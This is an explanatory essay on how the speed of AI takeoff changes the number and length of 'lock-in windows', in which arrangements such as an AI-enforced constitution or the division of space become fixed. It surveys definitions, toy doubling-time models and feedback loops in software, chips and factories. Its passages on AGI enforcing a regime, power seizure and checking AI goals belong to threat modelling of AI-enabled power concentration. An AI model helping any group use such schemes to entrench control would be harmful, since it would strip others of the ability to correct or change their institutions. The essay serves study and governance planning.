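# How takeoff speed changes the number and length of lock-in windows

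## What takeoff speed and lock-in windows are

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some large feature of the world, such as who governs it or which values its institutions serve, can turn out in far fewer ways. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to being far more capable than people. Advanced AI would give rulers, companies and whole societies new means of making an arrangement last. People may therefore settle such arrangements during takeoff, on purpose or by accident, and the speed of takeoff affects how much time they have to do it well.

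The philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped the discussion of both takeoff speed and lock-in. In 2005 he described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorted takeoffs by their length. Later writers have defined lock-in in several ways, and *What is lock-in?* collects some of their definitions. In one, by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, an early one by the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a singleton run by AI whose values never change.

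### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), defines lock-in more broadly. A feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards, when only a much-reduced set of possibilities keeps a non-trivial probability. The paper's examples include human extinction and a world in which many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible. The second example counts as lock-in even though the world keeps changing, because it rules out every future that depends on global coordination.

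Whether the definition is met depends on whose uncertainty counts. The three authors judge the stability of institutions by the forecast of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. If the same observer judges lock-in, then lock-in can happen without anyone alive noticing.

A more familiar definition of lock-in, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), is that key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who has the ability to make the change. The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar worry in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers who could relax their regime tomorrow but never will are a central case of lock-in, and a definition based on what is possible would exclude them. The uncertainty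 definition includes them, but Finnveden and his colleagues admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the settled view of a society that has deliberated for a long time and remains willing to reconsider.

MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but points out that it differs little from ordinary path dependence, in which outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Suppose five draft constitutions for a world government each have a 20% chance of prevailing. After a summit, one has a 60% chance and the others have 10% each. Ten years later, the favourite has a 97% chance. The definition allows us to date the lock-in to the summit, using a threshold of 60%, or to a decade later, using a threshold of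 95%. Any claim about when a lock-in happens, or how long people have before it does, depends on a threshold like this, which is usually unstated.

### A window from its opening to its closing

A lock-in window is the period between when people become able to shape an arrangement and when it becomes very hard to change. For example, MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

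Constitutions today depend on judges, soldiers and police to uphold them, and these people grow old, disagree and sometimes refuse orders. The window for an AI-enforced constitution opens when a government or coalition has both the standing to write the rules and a realistic prospect of AI that could uphold them. At this stage, people can still change the text by debating and voting.

MacAskill supposes a single dominant power, such as a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and have its enforcement as a goal, then gives that AGI the means to act. The AGI might run the country directly, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building armed systems loyal to something else. Next, the power stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers, set in training,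 that determine its behavior) in many places so that no single accident can destroy it. Finally, it periodically reloads the original to check that later versions, which have kept learning, still have the original goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of having a Supreme Court interpret them.

Changing the text gets harder at each stage. Once the AGI exists, an amendment requires retraining it. Once the AGI controls the police and the army, an opponent has to defeat them, so the window has closed or very nearly closed. The copies and the reloading add protection against accidents and slow drift.

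The constitution's text determines what is locked in, though. Finnveden and his colleagues note that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. If the constitution allows amendment by popular vote, the AI enforcing it protects that process and blocks any other way of changing the constitution. The voting procedure is then locked in, but voters can still change policies.

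MacAskill thinks a single country could carry out the scheme within its borders, without a world government. He also thinks two countries could bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Verifying this would require reading the AIs' goals from their weights, which he treats as possible in principle, given future advances.

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the longer technical case. It argues with some confidence that digital error correction and spare copies can preserve the content of a set of values for as long as anyone maintains the hardware, and that an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could defend itself, at least against anyone on Earth. It expresses less confidence that people can build AI with exactly the intended goals, or keep those goals from shifting as the system learns. It also says that such institutions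 might not be feasible immediately after AGI arrives, because the stabilising features could take more time to develop. The arrival of AGI is therefore a poor marker for the end of the window, because some of the time for shaping the constitution may come afterwards, while enforcement is still unreliable.

### Closing before the technology exists

The window can also end much earlier than you would expect from the technology alone, because of what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can be nearly sure of only ten more years in power. They could use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty.

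The doubling matters more than the starting figure. Ten terms that start at ten years and double each time add up to 10,230 years. If each term has a 95% chance of running its full length, the leaders and their chosen successors have about a 60% chance of lasting through all ten. With the same 95% chance per term, a government that renewed its hold every ten years would need 1,023 terms to last as long, and its chance of doing so would be practically zero.

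With the constitution added back to this story, the leaders take power in 2030 with ten safe years ahead of them, and AI able to enforce a constitution becomes available in 2036. If they intend to use it, an informed observer can already predict in 2030 roughly whose constitution it will enforce. By the uncertainty definition, the window then closes in 2030, six years before anyone could build the enforcing system, even if the leaders haven't chosen the text. Finnveden and his colleagues observe that a group can make its position stable first and decide what to do with it over the following centuries, in which case there may be no sharp moment of lock-in.

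MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American Founding Fathers may turn out to have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its constitution. That condition is far from certain to be met, and the historical record is mostly evidence against his view. Rulers have always had reasons to turn ten years of power into twenty, but they have usually failed, as Hitler did when his "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years.

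*AGI and Lock-in* answers this objection by arguing that each cause of past failure could disappear: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. A coup, for instance, usually needs soldiers who change sides or stand by, and an army of reliably loyal machines would do neither. The argument is weaker for ageing and death. The paper cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. So escape velocity seems to depend mainly on loyal automated force and the absence of strong rivals, and much less on rulers who live forever.

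How long a leader must hold power without the enforcing technology also depends on takeoff speed. A leader who would otherwise have to stay in power for six years before the technology arrives needs to last only six months if AI progress brings it that soon.

A lock-in window closely resembles what political scientists call a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) describes this as a relatively short period in which the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints on politics loosen, so that powerful actors have more options and their choices can matter far more. A long stretch of self-reinforcing stability follows. "Short" here means short compared with the legacy. Five years of constitution-making are brief if the resulting regime lasts a century, but not if it falls after six years. By the same standard, a fifty-year lock-in window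 is brief if its legacy lasts thousands of years, although fifty years is ample time for a legislature to act. To judge whether there is enough time to act, people need the window's length in months or years, which estimates of takeoff speed try to provide. Lock-in also differs from critical junctures in how long the legacy might last. In the framework of Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, every legacy must end at some point, whereas writers on lock-in worry about legacies that might last as long as civilisation does.

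### Three measures of takeoff speed

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objects on the blog Planned Obsolescence that both endpoints are hard to define precisely, and that effects in the outside world would be easier to define.

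Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed such a test in 2018, based on world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to last for years, not months or decades, so Bostrom would call Christiano's slow takeoff moderate. In many arguments about "slow takeoff", people have misunderstood each other because one side meant decades and the other meant a few years.

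Christiano's test measures how sharply growth accelerates, so even a change that takes a thousand years can count as fast. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years. He found two apparent cases that were faster than "slow". Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the evidence for that period is thin.

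Tom Davidson, who wrote a detailed model of takeoff, measures the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes these milestones as shares of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and reports his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Davidson's work tracks several quantities, and Cotra describes economic output as the central one. Davidson's measure ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so the two can give different takeoff lengths even when people agree about what happened.

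An invented case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030, all of them at the start of 2033, and is far beyond human ability a year later. In one version, firms are slow to use it. World output grows by 5% a year until the start of 2034, about 22% in total, and then doubles within a year. In the other, firms adopt AI as soon as it works, and output doubles between the start of 2030 and the start of 2034, then doubles again during 2034.

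| Measure | What it tracks | Slow adoption | Quick adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI to superintelligence | One year: moderate | One year: moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | Fast | Slow |
| Davidson | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Three years | Three years |

The AI systems are identical in both versions, and Christiano's verdict changes because firms used them differently. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the same point. If the AI-driven part of the economy grows quickly from a tiny base, it barely shows in total output until just before it dominates, so a gradual technical advance looks abrupt in the growth figures.

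Cotra prefers a different measure, the number of years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, that the world makes in each calendar year. No single measure works for every window. The constitution depends mostly on what AI systems can do, so a measure of capability suits it best. The division of space depends on rockets and factories, which could lag far behind AI capability. For windows in general, it makes sense to measure takeoff speed as the time between AI that does a modest share of cognitive work (Davidson's starting point) and AI far more capable than people (Bostrom's endpoint). The early starting point matters because people may be able to shape a constitution well before AI matches humans at everything.

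### Continuity and timelines

Speed is separate from continuity. Progress is continuous if capability rises through intermediate levels at a rate people could have foreseen, and discontinuous if it jumps well past its earlier trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts a sudden step in the rate of improvement as a discontinuity, and notes that a smooth curve can produce a fast takeoff if it is steep enough. A capability that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years without any jump. Progress could also be slow and discontinuous, if AI improved very little over twenty years apart from one leap in the middle. Astral Codex Ten compares smooth, fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but skiing down would still be very dangerous. How likely jumps are is a separate dispute. A smooth path gives some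 warning of what comes next, though there may be little time to act on it.

Takeoff speed also differs from timelines, which are about when takeoff begins rather than how long it lasts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has laid out a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for this view. On this argument, starting early means that only a handful of companies need to coordinate. It also means a smaller "compute overhang", the stock of computing power that AI developers could suddenly use to drive a rapid burst of progress.

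Others expect the opposite, that a later start will go with a slower takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that if AI research becomes fully automated only around 2045, the takeoff that follows will probably be slower than after an earlier start, and Cotra also thinks slower takeoffs probably go with longer timelines. The two positions may be less opposed than they look, because the reason for a late start matters. If AI arrives late because it is hard to build, that is some evidence that the later stages will be hard too. A delay caused by governments halting large training runs gives no such evidence, and if chip factories kept working through the halt, the takeoff could be shorter when it came.

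## How the rate of progress sets the length of a window

Some lock-in windows close because AI has become good enough at something. For example, the window for an AI-enforced constitution closes roughly when AI can run an army and a police force without human help. The faster AI improves, the sooner such a window closes. A simple model illustrates how much sooner, but its numbers are invented and it is not a published result.

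### Doublings and rounds of decision

Suppose a single number measures AI capability and doubles at a steady rate. A window opens when the number reaches some level and closes k doublings later, so the window's length is k times the doubling time. If k = 6, capability grows 64-fold while the window is open. The window lasts six years if capability doubles every 12 months, two years if it doubles every 4 months, and six months if it doubles every month.

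Whether six months is enough depends on how quickly people can act. Suppose a government needs 18 months to notice a change, decide what to do and carry it out. This figure is also an assumption, but a plausible one. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists three US federal provisions touching on AI that took 435, 445 and 664 days from proposal to enactment, or about 14 to 22 months for that step alone. Dividing the window's length by the reaction time gives the number of rounds of decision-making that fit inside it.

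| Doubling time | Length of a six-doubling window | Rounds of decision, at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 years | 4 |
| 4 months | 2 years | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 0.33 |

With four rounds, a government can pass a law, see how it works and correct it three times. With 1.3 rounds, it can pass the law but has no time to correct it. With a third of a round, a law the government starts working on when the window opens takes effect a year after the window closes.

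In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) describes the same threshold in organisations. Leaders are unlikely to deal with a challenge that develops faster than they can notice, understand and react to it. His example is an empire whose army reaches a rebellious province only after the rebels have dug in. Empires dealt with this by giving local governors the power to respond. Similarly, if a window were too short for a legislature to act, the decision would probably fall to whoever could act in time, such as a company's board or a president with emergency powers.

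A government can also act before the window opens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important capability changes with the time an adequate response takes. It warns that a shorter interval doesn't by itself show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing rules may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may hold a system back until controls are ready. Sandberg mentions "cached" actions, which people plan in advance so they can start them quickly.

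But acting early is hard. To finish an 18-month process before a six-month window closes, a government has to start 12 months before the window opens. If AI capability doubles every month, it doubles 12 times in those 12 months, so the government has to start when AI has about one four-thousandth of the capability that opens the window. Few legislators would see the need at that point, and those who did might write the wrong rule. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some current rules apply to AI models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model runs, which may make these thresholds less effective.

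### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

AI that helps with AI research could make each doubling shorter than the one before. According to Astral Codex Ten, the early stages of such a process take slightly less time than people would naively expect, and the later stages take much less.

Suppose a window spans six doublings, the first doubling takes 4 months, and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. The first window then lasts about 11.8 months, the second about 1.4 months, and the third about five days. At a steady 4 months per doubling, every window would last 24 months, about twice as long as the first window here and 17 times as long as the second. To finish an 18-month process before the second window closes, a government would have to begin almost five months before the first doubling starts.

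Taken literally, these numbers lead to infinite capability after 13.3 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord discusses Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which has the same property. In that model, AI researchers run on computers and keep making those computers faster, so every doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and capability becomes infinite after four years. A six-doubling window that opened at the start would last three years and eleven months, and the next six-doubling window would last 22 days.

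Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Something will slow the process before then, and what slows it matters a great deal for the later windows. He thinks the most likely limit is the "generation time", the time it takes to complete one cycle of AI improving AI. This ranges from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for a better way of training one, to decades for a new way of making chips. He expects each kind of cycle to have a minimum length. Once a cycle reaches that minimum, growth settles into a fast but steady exponential if each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor.

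If the doubling time in the example above cannot fall below one month, the first window barely changes, from 11.8 months to 12.1, but the second lengthens from 1.4 months to six.

A minimum generation time doesn't always imply a minimum doubling time, because each pass around the loop might bring a larger gain than the last. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. On the smooth curve he fits to this pattern, successive windows of six doublings last about 9.1, 3.8 and 2.9 months, and keep shrinking by smaller amounts.

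So two patterns can give fairly similar first windows, of nine months and a year, but the third window lasts nearly three months in the first pattern and five days in the second. Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period cannot show which kind of growth is under way without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Forecasts of the length of a late window are therefore much less reliable than forecasts for an early one.

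Windows could also get longer again. Ord expects capability to level off eventually, at some limit of hardware, algorithms, training data or intelligence itself. In the model, each doubling takes longer as capability approaches that limit, and growth in capability alone never closes a window whose closing level is above the limit.

Windows could become very short even if the curve of progress kept the same shape. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster, so that each year brought a decade of progress. A six-year window would then last just over seven months.

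### How many windows a government can handle

An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI that improves AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect it to require many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including who controls automated armies, what legal rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. Each of these decisions could have its own lock-in window.

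If everything speeds up by the same factor, the number and order of windows stay the same, but a government can handle fewer of them one at a time.

Suppose a new window opens every three doublings and stays open for six doublings. With doubling times of 12, 4 and 1 months, windows open 36, 12 and 3 months apart. A government that takes 18 months to react can deal with one window before the next opens only when the doubling time is 12 months, and it then has 18 months to spare.

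When capability doubles every 4 months, the second window opens at month 12, while the government is still busy with the first. It turns to the second window at month 18 and finishes at month 36, just as that window closes. The third closes at month 48, six months before the government could finish with it. If the government skips the third, it can handle the fourth and fifth, but then it has to skip the sixth. Working on one window at a time, it can handle two out of every three. With a second team working in parallel, it could handle them all.

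More teams wouldn't help when capability doubles every month, because each window closes a year before an 18-month process could finish. By the time the government's decision about the first window takes effect, five windows have closed, including the first. The government also falls behind in the accelerating example. Its windows open 8.8 months apart, then 3 months, then 1 month, so the first four all open before the government has finished its first decision.

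People who say a takeoff has "many" or "few" decision points could therefore be counting either windows or the occasions when a government can make a decision. A fast takeoff could have as many windows as a slow one but give a legislature only one chance to act, or none.

### A century in a decade

To illustrate rapid change, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

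The political events in this compressed decade matter most for lock-in. Thirty newly independent states form and write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months. Some of those arrangements have proved very hard to change. For example, the five permanent members of the Security Council still have the vetoes that the United Nations Charter gave them in 1945. Delegates in San Francisco took two months to settle that Charter, and at ten times the speed they would have had six days.

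Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement, made with hindsight, but it is consistent with the common worry about hurried decisions.

In the thought experiment, the damage comes from some processes speeding up more than others, not from speed itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if every process in history had run ten times faster, history would have followed the same course. President Kennedy would have thought ten times faster too, so his 20 minutes would have felt like more than three hours. Sandberg also argued in 2018 that nothing would change if everything sped up equally.

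The problem is that technology speeds up while people still need the same time to think, argue and learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the story, in which technology advances over the real hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions also have schedules that don't adjust to events. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the Food and Drug Administration to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times faster and the rule stayed the same, those 15 days would bring as much technological change as five months do now.

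AI could also help people decide faster. But on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects companies to hand work to AI much sooner than governments do, because governments worry about privacy, procurement and the legitimacy of giving power to machines. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock. MacAskill doubted that this would be anywhere near enough. A legislature that now works 40 hours a week would have at most 4.2 times as many working hours if it sat for all 168, while technology in the thought experiment has sped up tenfold.

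If companies do speed up more than governments, they can make more decisions than governments in the same window. In six months, a company that can react in one month has time for six decisions in a row, while a government that needs 18 months gets only a third of the way through one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that a century of progress in a decade would be worse overall than the usual pace. But MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he personally expects it to be too fast, and that economic growth of about 10% a year seems good to him.

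There is also a case for getting through a dangerous period quickly. Sandberg, drawing on Bostrom, distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as the world stays in some dangerous condition, from "transition risks", which come from the change itself. Suppose that while a constitution is still open to change, there is a 3% chance each year that someone seizes power and writes the rules alone. The risk is about 17% over six years but only 1.5% over six months. A short window is safer if most of the danger is state risk like this, but more dangerous if the main worry is that people will write a bad constitution in a hurry.

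### Windows that follow the calendar

Uneven acceleration also changes the order of events. Elections happen at fixed intervals and factories take time to build, so windows that depend on them may not shrink when AI improves faster.

The United States elects a president every four years. A six-year window always contains at least one presidential election. A two-year window that opens at a random time has a 50% chance of containing one, and a six-month window has a 12.5% chance. When AI improves quickly, the window is short, so whoever holds office when it opens will probably still be in office when it closes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related argument that the people who will be in charge during an intelligence explosion have to be chosen beforehand, because political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last for years and replacing a leader can take months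 or longer.

The rate of progress can also change which of two windows closes first. Suppose the windows for an AI-enforced constitution and for dividing up the solar system's resources open on the same day. The constitution's window closes after six doublings of AI capability, and the window for space closes after four years, when the first country has built enough rockets and factories to take what it wants.

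If AI capability doubles every 12 months, countries finish dividing up space two years before the constitution becomes fixed, so the country that did best in space can use its new wealth to influence the constitution. If capability doubles every 4 months, the constitution becomes fixed two years before countries finish dividing up space, so its AI enforcers can decide who gets what. The rate of progress alone may therefore change which side has the bargaining power.

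The four-year figure for building rockets is a simplification, because AI would speed up construction too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industry to grow very fast eventually, as robots build more robots. But they expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. Construction would therefore speed up later than research that needs only computers.

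People can sometimes choose the order. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the solar system for a time, or to send them only with wide approval. This would leave the division of other star systems undecided until people could use superintelligent AI to help them think about it.

### Choosing the measure and the closing level

The threshold model treats capability as one number, but the number of doublings in a window depends on how capability is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

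A program that climbs from 1,500 to 3,000 Elo points has doubled its rating once, but it has doubled its odds of beating a fixed opponent about twelve and a half times. The climb takes the same number of months by either measure. An estimate of the window's length will be wrong if it takes k, the number of doublings, from one measure and the doubling time from the other.

Measures of AI progress differ just as much. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, so six doublings take about six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the number of near-frontier AI systems companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, the number doubles every 2.6 months, and six doublings take less than 16 months.

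Neither figure shows when AI could enforce a constitution. A better measure might be how long an AI police force could work without a serious mistake. But Ord shows that as a system approaches perfect reliability, the average time between its failures rises towards infinity, while the share of tasks it does correctly approaches 100%. AI could therefore reach the closing level next year even if that level is infinitely many doublings away in time between failures.

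The length of a window also depends on whether the capability exists only in laboratories or is in everyday use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which AI improves quickly in laboratories but spreads slowly through the economy. In that case, the constitution's window would stay open after the first suitable AI existed, for as long as the army and police still depended on people.

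Politics also affects the level of capability at which a window closes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China promise to share power and benefits, whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence. Both might sign while neither knows who will win, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has clearly won, it has no reason to sign, so the window closes. This could happen at almost any level of capability.

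In the threshold model, a mistake about k matters as much as a mistake about speed. If k could be anywhere from 3 to 12, a forecaster who knew that the doubling time was exactly 4 months could still only predict that the window would last between one and four years.

Governments can also change k. Suppose a country bans fully automated armies until AI passes a demanding safety test, which moves the closing level from six doublings to nine. The ban adds three years to the window if capability doubles every 12 months, but only three months if it doubles every month. A ban with a fixed term of three years adds three years at any speed, if the government can enforce it.

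## Which feedback loops set the speed and the order of windows

How quickly AI capability doubles, and whether each doubling comes sooner than the last, depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could do this: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better computer chips, and robots build more chip factories. The loops have very different delays and depend on different companies and countries, so the length of a lock-in window, and who has a say in it, depend on which loop drives progress while the window is open.

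### Software, chips and factories

In the software loop, AI does the work of the researchers at an AI company. It finds better training methods, creates training data and gets more out of the computing power that models use when they run. Better software makes the AI a better researcher, which leads to even better software. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improving a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples, takes much less time.

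In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the chipmaking machines). Faster chips can run more AI researchers, which then work on the next chip. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but they need far longer to print enough chips to matter. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate from Nvidia's sales that it takes a year to make as many chips as already exist.

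In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them. A new chip factory currently takes years to build.

AI will probably take over the work in the same order: AI research, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can observe how their own researchers work and generate the training data they need. Chip researchers work outside these companies, often learn their craft from a senior colleague, and test ideas in physical experiments, so AI has less to learn from and gets slower feedback. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

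AI might eventually shorten all these delays. In the paper's appendix, Davidson and colleagues estimate how far by looking at fruit flies, whose numbers, and therefore brains, can double in about a day. If machines could match that, "effective compute" might double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. (Effective compute is the computing power used to develop AI, adjusted for better software, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles it.) A window of six doublings would then last six days. Davidson and colleagues offer this as a theoretical limit, not a forecast.

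### When progress keeps accelerating

Handing research over to AI gives a one-off increase in speed. After that, progress accelerates only if doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output.

Suppose an AI company's researchers are all AI systems, and that each doubling of software quality lets the company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of quality takes twice as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work, so it arrives in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long.

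The evidence on r is weakest for software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated values between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of software, a range that includes both slowing and accelerating progress. For chips, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though the figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled while laboratories stayed the same. For factories, doubling the number of robots can double the number they build, and any improvement in their design raises output further.

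| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten on Earth, 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance of acceleration, roughly, when the software and chip technology loops run together, and about 90% when all three do. They call these numbers very rough, and the estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the true chances are lower. The slow loops are the most likely to keep accelerating, so we can be more confident that windows would become short eventually, after years of building factories, than that they would become short soon after AI takes over AI research.

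### How many windows, and who takes part

A loop's room for growth limits how many windows it can take people through. The software loop's twelve factors of ten are about 40 doublings. If a new window began every six doublings of effective compute, the software loop would have room for six complete windows, software and chip technology together for ten, and all three loops for twelve without using energy from space.

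A software explosion could also stop well before its limit. In what Davidson and colleagues call the "bumpy" scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows down until better chips and more factories get progress going again. That is about ten doublings, enough for only one complete window. Software alone also can't open windows that depend on rockets and factories, such as the one for dividing up space.

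The bumpy scenario would produce a short window, then long ones, then short ones again. A government that missed the first would have time to prepare for the next. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip design can't sustain acceleration without new factories, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year. At that rate, six doublings would take nearly 22 months, enough for a government that needs 18 months to act. Later windows would shrink as the factories multiplied. The "rapid" scenario has no slow period like the bumpy one's, because software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the chip loops before the software loop runs down.

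The loops also differ in who controls them. In a software explosion, power lies with whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms, probably American companies, or perhaps just one if it gets far enough ahead. Once progress depends on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their role in the supply chain. The Dutch government could hold up ASML's exports until it got a seat at the negotiations. An explosion that needs new factories would involve many more countries, including China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries might have an advantage in such an explosion, because they tend to regulate construction less and may be able to save and invest more.

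The longer windows would also have more participants, which makes it harder for one company to decide everything. But a treaty between a dozen governments takes longer than a vote by a company's board, so negotiations would use up some of the extra time.

### A model of the software explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the software loop alone. Their simulation starts when a company has AI that can do all of its research. They define this as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the company's research labour by 900. The company's stock of chips stays the same throughout. The time for each doubling of software follows from the time for the one before:

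next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%, because the researchers get in each other's way and share the same chips. The value of r falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so progress eventually slows.

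Estimating r takes a lot of judgement. Epoch's best data, on the training of computer-vision models, gives about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then reduce it to 3 because the number of chips no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get easy discoveries from each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements will probably be harder to find by 2030. The final estimate is just above 1, the value at which progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

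Surveys of AI researchers and simple calculations suggested that AI of roughly this ability would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 5 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. They estimated that software could improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, before reaching its limit. They are least sure of this input, which rests on a comparison with how efficiently people learn and on guesses about how much better than a human brain a learning system could be.

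The simulation draws random values from these ranges many times and counts the outcomes. At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years of progress do in about 20%. These shares fall to about 40% and 10% if the same progress must happen within four months. Three years of progress separates GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and take only the broad pattern seriously.

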